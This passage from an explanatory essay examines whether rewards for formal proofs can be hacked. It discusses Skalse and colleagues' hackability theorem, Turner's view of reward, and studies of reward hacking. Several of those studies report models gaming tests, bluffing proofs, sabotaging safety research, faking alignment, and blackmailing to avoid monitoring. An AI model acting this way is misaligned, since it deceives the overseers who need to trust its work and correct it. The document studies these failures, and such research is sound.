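Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms, because no choice scores higher than another while leaving more rooms dirty. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

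The proof checker's reward is hackable in the three-statement test even when the checker is perfect. The honest prover gets a reward of 2 and the model that reports the misstatement gets 1, but the designers prefer the second model.

Suppose instead that every statement is faithful and provable and the checker is perfect, but the designers also care a little about clarity:

| Output | Value to the designers | Checker's reward |
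|---|---|---|
| Clear proof | 1 | 1 |
| Obscure but valid proof | 0.9 | 1 |
| No valid proof | 0 | 0 |

If a model always produces the same kind of output, these rewards are unhackable. The checker gives clear and obscure proofs the same reward, but it never gives a worse output a higher reward than a better one. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy a *simplification* of the true reward.

However, a language model's outputs are usually partly random, which changes the result. Suppose one model writes a clear proof 95% of the time and otherwise fails, so it averages 0.95 on both the checker's reward and the designers'. Another model always writes obscure proofs, which earn 1 from the checker but are worth only 0.9 to the designers. The second model gets a higher average reward from the checker, even though it is worse by the designers' standard.

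Skalse and colleagues prove that this nearly always happens. If a model may choose among all random policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The main idea is simple:

1. If two rewards never conflict, some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. In the example, these are always writing a clear proof and always failing.
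2. Mix the two by following the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Both averages rise steadily as λ increases.
3. Any other policy equals one of these mixtures in true reward and one in proxy reward. Always writing obscure proofs equals the 90% mixture in true reward and the 100% mixture in proxy reward.
4. If those percentages differ, take a mixture halfway between them, here 95%. It is better than the policy on one reward and worse on the other, so the rewards are hackable.
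5. The rewards can therefore be unhackable only if the percentages agree for every policy, which means that both rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds when we consider only nearly optimal policies, meaning all those whose proxy reward is within a fixed margin of the best, whatever the margin. In the example, a model that writes clear proofs 99.9% of the time is nearly optimal, but the checker still ranks it below the model that always writes obscure proofs.

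The exception is a finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently. For any such set, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or ranking the policies the same way as the true reward. In the setting that Skalse and colleagues study, there are finitely many policies that never choose at random, such as a prover that always picks its most likely next token. But the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, not that the checker's reward is one. In the three-statement test, the checker's reward is not one, because both the honest prover and the model that reports the misstatement can avoid randomness.

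Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when it serves as a proxy for human values in general. A reward for proofs is about as narrow as a reward can be, so this conclusion applies to it however good the checker is.

"Hackable" covers conflicts of any size, so the conclusion is less alarming than it sounds. In the clarity example, the checker's reward is never below the designers' value and never more than 0.1 above it, so a change that raises the checker's score can lower the value to the designers by at most 0.1. But on a misstated theorem, the same checker can give a full point to a proof that is worth nothing to them. Skalse and colleagues suggest an approximate version of their definition that would ignore small conflicts, and they stress that a hackable reward often doesn't lead to hacking in practice.

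A large conflict between the proxy and true rewards can also be harmless. An agent that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would get a low proxy reward and a very high true reward, but Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent is very unlikely to do this while learning to wash dishes.

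## What would a correct reward leave open about the trained model?

Suppose the checker never makes a mistake and every formal statement matches what people meant. If training then reached an optimal policy, and people used the model only on statements like those in training, its proofs would leave little to worry about. Real training stops long before it reaches an optimal policy, and people use models for other things.

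### Correct proofs that training neglects

A prover can only learn from proofs it happens to write, and it learns more from some of those than from others. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a Lean prover with ordinary GRPO on about 9,600 theorems. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained model did much better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with several hundred.

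Some arithmetic helps to explain this. If a model proves a theorem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose training raises p, the chance that a single attempt proves a given theorem, by a fifth. If p was 1/2, success on a single attempt rises from 50% to 60%, but the model was already almost certain to succeed within 512 attempts. If p was 1/512, a single attempt still almost always fails, but the chance of success within 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%. So a model that gets many attempts gains mainly when training makes its rare correct proofs more common.

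GRPO mostly failed to make rare correct proofs more likely. Andre He and colleagues ranked the accepted proofs of each theorem by how likely the original model was to write them. Training usually raised the probability of the likeliest proofs but almost never that of the rarest. GRPO's advantage formula doesn't predict this difference, since it treats all accepted proofs of a theorem alike. The researchers suspect a bias in how the optimizer updates the network.

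They got better results by changing the reward. An accepted proof that the model was already very likely to write now earned about 0.75, and a very unlikely one earned about 1. During one pass through the training theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the untrained model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860 and the version with the altered reward solved 8,023. (That version also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, which did not help much by itself.)

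Incomplete exploration can also prevent a model from learning to reward hack. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that many current models probably didn't learn some kinds of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them in training.

### Habits that fit the training problems

Limited training data also leaves open which strategy the model has learned. Suppose every training theorem is an inequality that the tactic `nlinarith`, which handles nonlinear arithmetic, can prove. A model that always starts with `nlinarith` gets full reward, and so does a model that chooses a tactic to suit the goal. The first model's habit fails on a theorem about groups, and the reward would have penalized it there, but training included no such theorem. The agent that learned to head for red things instead of doors had the same problem.

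With a sound checker still in place, this kind of failure is fairly harmless. Lean rejects the bad proof, and the user learns that the model can't prove the theorem. But a bad habit could go unnoticed in output that nobody checks, such as the model's explanation of what it has proved.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks it is a mistake to expect a model to adopt its reward as a goal. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* and later writing, he argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. He compares it to a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to look like one. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might give it a treat for lifting its front paws, because this helps the dog learn to stand.

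Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A prover of this kind would choose a fake proof that Lean accepts over a real one that runs out of time. A prover that has learned an exploit isn't necessarily a reward optimizer, since it may only have a habit of writing `apply?` in certain places.

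Turner also argues that dividing alignment into outer and inner parts turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. To solve outer alignment in the strong sense he criticizes, developers would need a reward that correctly scores every plan a very capable system could think of, including plans chosen to exploit mistakes in the scoring. To solve inner alignment, they would need a model that cares only about that score, which would give it a motive to look for such plans. He considers both unnecessary, since people care about friends and family without trying to maximize the reward signals in their brains. He would rather study which rewards produce good values in a model.

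Turner's criticism of outer alignment fits proof checking poorly. He accepts that developers can simply reward a chess program for winning. Rewarding a valid proof of a correct statement is similar, because nobody has to invent a score for every possible plan.

But his point about the purpose of a reward still holds, and the experiment by He and colleagues illustrates it. Someone who wants a theorem proved has no reason to value a common proof less than a rare one. The plain reward of 1 or 0 therefore matches what people want more closely than the altered reward does, yet the altered reward produced a prover that solved more theorems.

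Turner limits his claim to methods such as PPO, the algorithm GRPO derives from. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do target reward. AlphaProof is a plausible example, because its search relies partly on an estimate of the steps remaining, which is an estimate of future reward. The search therefore does optimize for reward, but only by choosing tactics inside a proof.

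### Can a model's goal agree with a reward?

*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* argues that perfect inner alignment may not even be a meaningful aim, because there is no general way to say whether the training objective and the model's own objective agree. The training objective compares whole models, while a model's own objective, if it has one, compares things the model could do.

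One commenter replied with the example of two robots, one that wants to turn the world into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into staples. The robots choose among different actions, but they clearly disagree about what the world should be like.

Another commenter replied that if the training objective is an average of scores for individual outputs, we can ask whether the model's own objective ranks those outputs in the same way. A prover's average reward, V(π) = E[r(x, y)], has this form, so the comparison makes sense for proofs. However, agreement on the training statements wouldn't show how the model ranks anything else.

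### A faulty reward still predicts faults

*The behavioral selection model* accepts much of Turner's picture and uses it to make predictions. A pattern of computation gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. When a reward has a flaw, patterns that exploit the flaw score higher than the ones the developers intended, so the flaw indicates what kind of bad behaviour to expect. This predicts only a tendency, because what the model learned before reinforcement learning also matters, and training rarely gets a model to the best possible score.

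In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a prediction of this kind quantitatively. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model small logic problems, each with facts, rules and a goal, and asked whether the goal follows from the facts and rules. The model could answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. A checker tested both kinds of evidence.

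Bottman and Oblomkov then put a flaw in the reward on purpose. A claim of "derivable" without a valid proof still earned b points. On a problem where the goal does not follow, the model could therefore bluff and collect b for certain. Or it could answer honestly and earn r points if its list was right, which happened with probability p. Honesty pays better on average when

pr > b.

The model's lists were right 77% of the time before this training. If a bluff earns 0.5 and a correct list earns 0.6, honesty earns 0.77 × 0.6 ≈ 0.46 on average, so training should favour the bluff. Raising the reward for a correct list to 0.7 brings the average for honesty to about 0.54, and training should then favour honesty.

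The rule did well. No run in which honesty earned more reward at the start ended with the model mostly bluffing. This was true for the logic problems, for two models that judged computer programs, and for one that could decline to answer school mathematics problems. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the flaw and rewarded only valid evidence, the models gave the honest answer on 90% to 99.5% of the problems where the goal does not follow.

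But the reward alone did not determine how honest the model became. On harder logic problems, the payments made honesty worth slightly less than bluffing (pr/b = 0.92). Three runs trained with these payments from the start ended between 20% and 47% honest. In three other runs, the model first trained with a more generous reward for honesty and then switched to the same payments. It stayed at least 67% honest because it had by then become better at writing correct lists.

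The evidence on provers fits this reply to Turner. When the LongCat team repaired their reward and resumed training, the surge in cheating did not return. But nothing in the LongCat or DeepSeek cases shows that a prover had reward as a goal. The small DeepSeek model kept writing `apply?` proofs in Vamshi and Yang's experiments, which involved no training and no reward. A learned habit is the simplest explanation. Turner is probably right about what these models learned, but flaws in the reward still matter because they determine which habits training strengthens.

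### Does a habit of cheating spread?

A model that learns to exploit one grader might also exploit others, or start behaving badly in unrelated ways. Most of the evidence for this comes from programming.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Some exploits only require a particular comment in the code, and others are hard even for strong open models. EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits, they learned to cheat very slowly or not at all. Some of the apparent cheating was an honest attempt at a solution, with faulty code that passed weak tests.

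The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B (an open model from OpenAI) each found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. So two models with about the same ability to find exploits can differ greatly in how often they use them unprompted.

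Learning to cheat can also lead to other bad behaviour. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of harmless cheating. The models went on to cheat in new ways, and some became misaligned more broadly.

In a 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks used in the company's production training. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned.

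*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The study used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to pass anyway, such as ending the program before the tests ran. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

Jose and Stastny then tested these models in situations unrelated to coding. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor the model. In another, it could invent evidence that a human colleague had broken the law. Their misalignment score, an average of ten measures, rose as the models learned to cheat and ended between 0.25 and 0.36 in different runs. It did not rise this way in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

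Telling the model in its prompt that cheating was acceptable in this exercise prevented most of the increase in misalignment, even though the reward was unchanged. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that never did. This supports Turner's view that a reward's effect on a model depends on more than which behavior is rewarded.

Teaching the same idea in advance did not work. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful and acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its scores were higher than before, between 0.37 and 0.55. So a model's stated attitude to cheating is a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change it.

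Attempts with other open models have produced frequent cheating with little or no change in their behaviour elsewhere, so the effect depends on the model. It may also depend on how the model learns about the exploits.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on a model trained to write Lean proofs. Bottman and Oblomkov came closest, but they measured honesty on the tasks they had trained the models to do, not on unrelated ones. Breitner observed that agents had not attacked Lean unless someone told them to, but that observation is also about proofs.

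A good start would be to run Jose and Stastny's tests on the LongCat team's two models, one trained with the exploitable reward and the other with the repaired reward, although the second model had probably begun to cheat before the repair.

If cheating on proofs does lead to misbehavior elsewhere, a correct reward also helps outside mathematics, because training has no cheating to reinforce. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a version of their coding tasks with all the loopholes closed, and those models were less misaligned than the ones that had learned to cheat.

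### Good at proving or well-intentioned?

Even a correct reward for proofs covers only proofs. It gives the same score to an honest model and to one that writes the same proofs but lies to people who ask for medical advice.

Training a model on one task may not improve closely related skills. *LeanPRM* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on solving mathematics problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.0% to 47.5%. But the model's ability to check written proofs changed by no more than one percentage point on one benchmark and fell on all the others.

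*FormalRewardBench* (2026) found a more extreme example in the small DeepSeek prover. In the test, a model is given two proofs and must pick the correct one. The prover picked correctly 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% of the time when it came second, so it was mostly picking whichever proof came first. A model can learn to write proofs that pass Lean without learning to recognize a correct proof. Training can also weaken a model's other abilities. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports some loss in informal reasoning, which the team considered acceptable.

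Calling a prover "aligned" can therefore mean either that it does what its users want when they ask for a proof or that it is well-intentioned in general. If the model's only output goes to a checker, the narrower meaning covers most of what matters. A general-purpose model that also talks to people, runs programs and helps with research needs to be aligned in the general sense too.

A correct reward only partly constrains the trained model's motivations. *The behavioral selection model* describes several kinds of motivation that could all earn the highest reward. One model might be motivated by the reward itself. Another might have an unrelated long-term goal and cooperate during training so that people will use it afterward. A third might have several narrower drives that together produce the right behaviour.

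When the reward is flawed, all of these can outscore a model that wants to do what its developers intended. When the reward is correct, that model can score as well as the others, but no better. If they all write the same valid proofs, they get the same reward, and what the model learned before this training may decide which motivation it ends up with.
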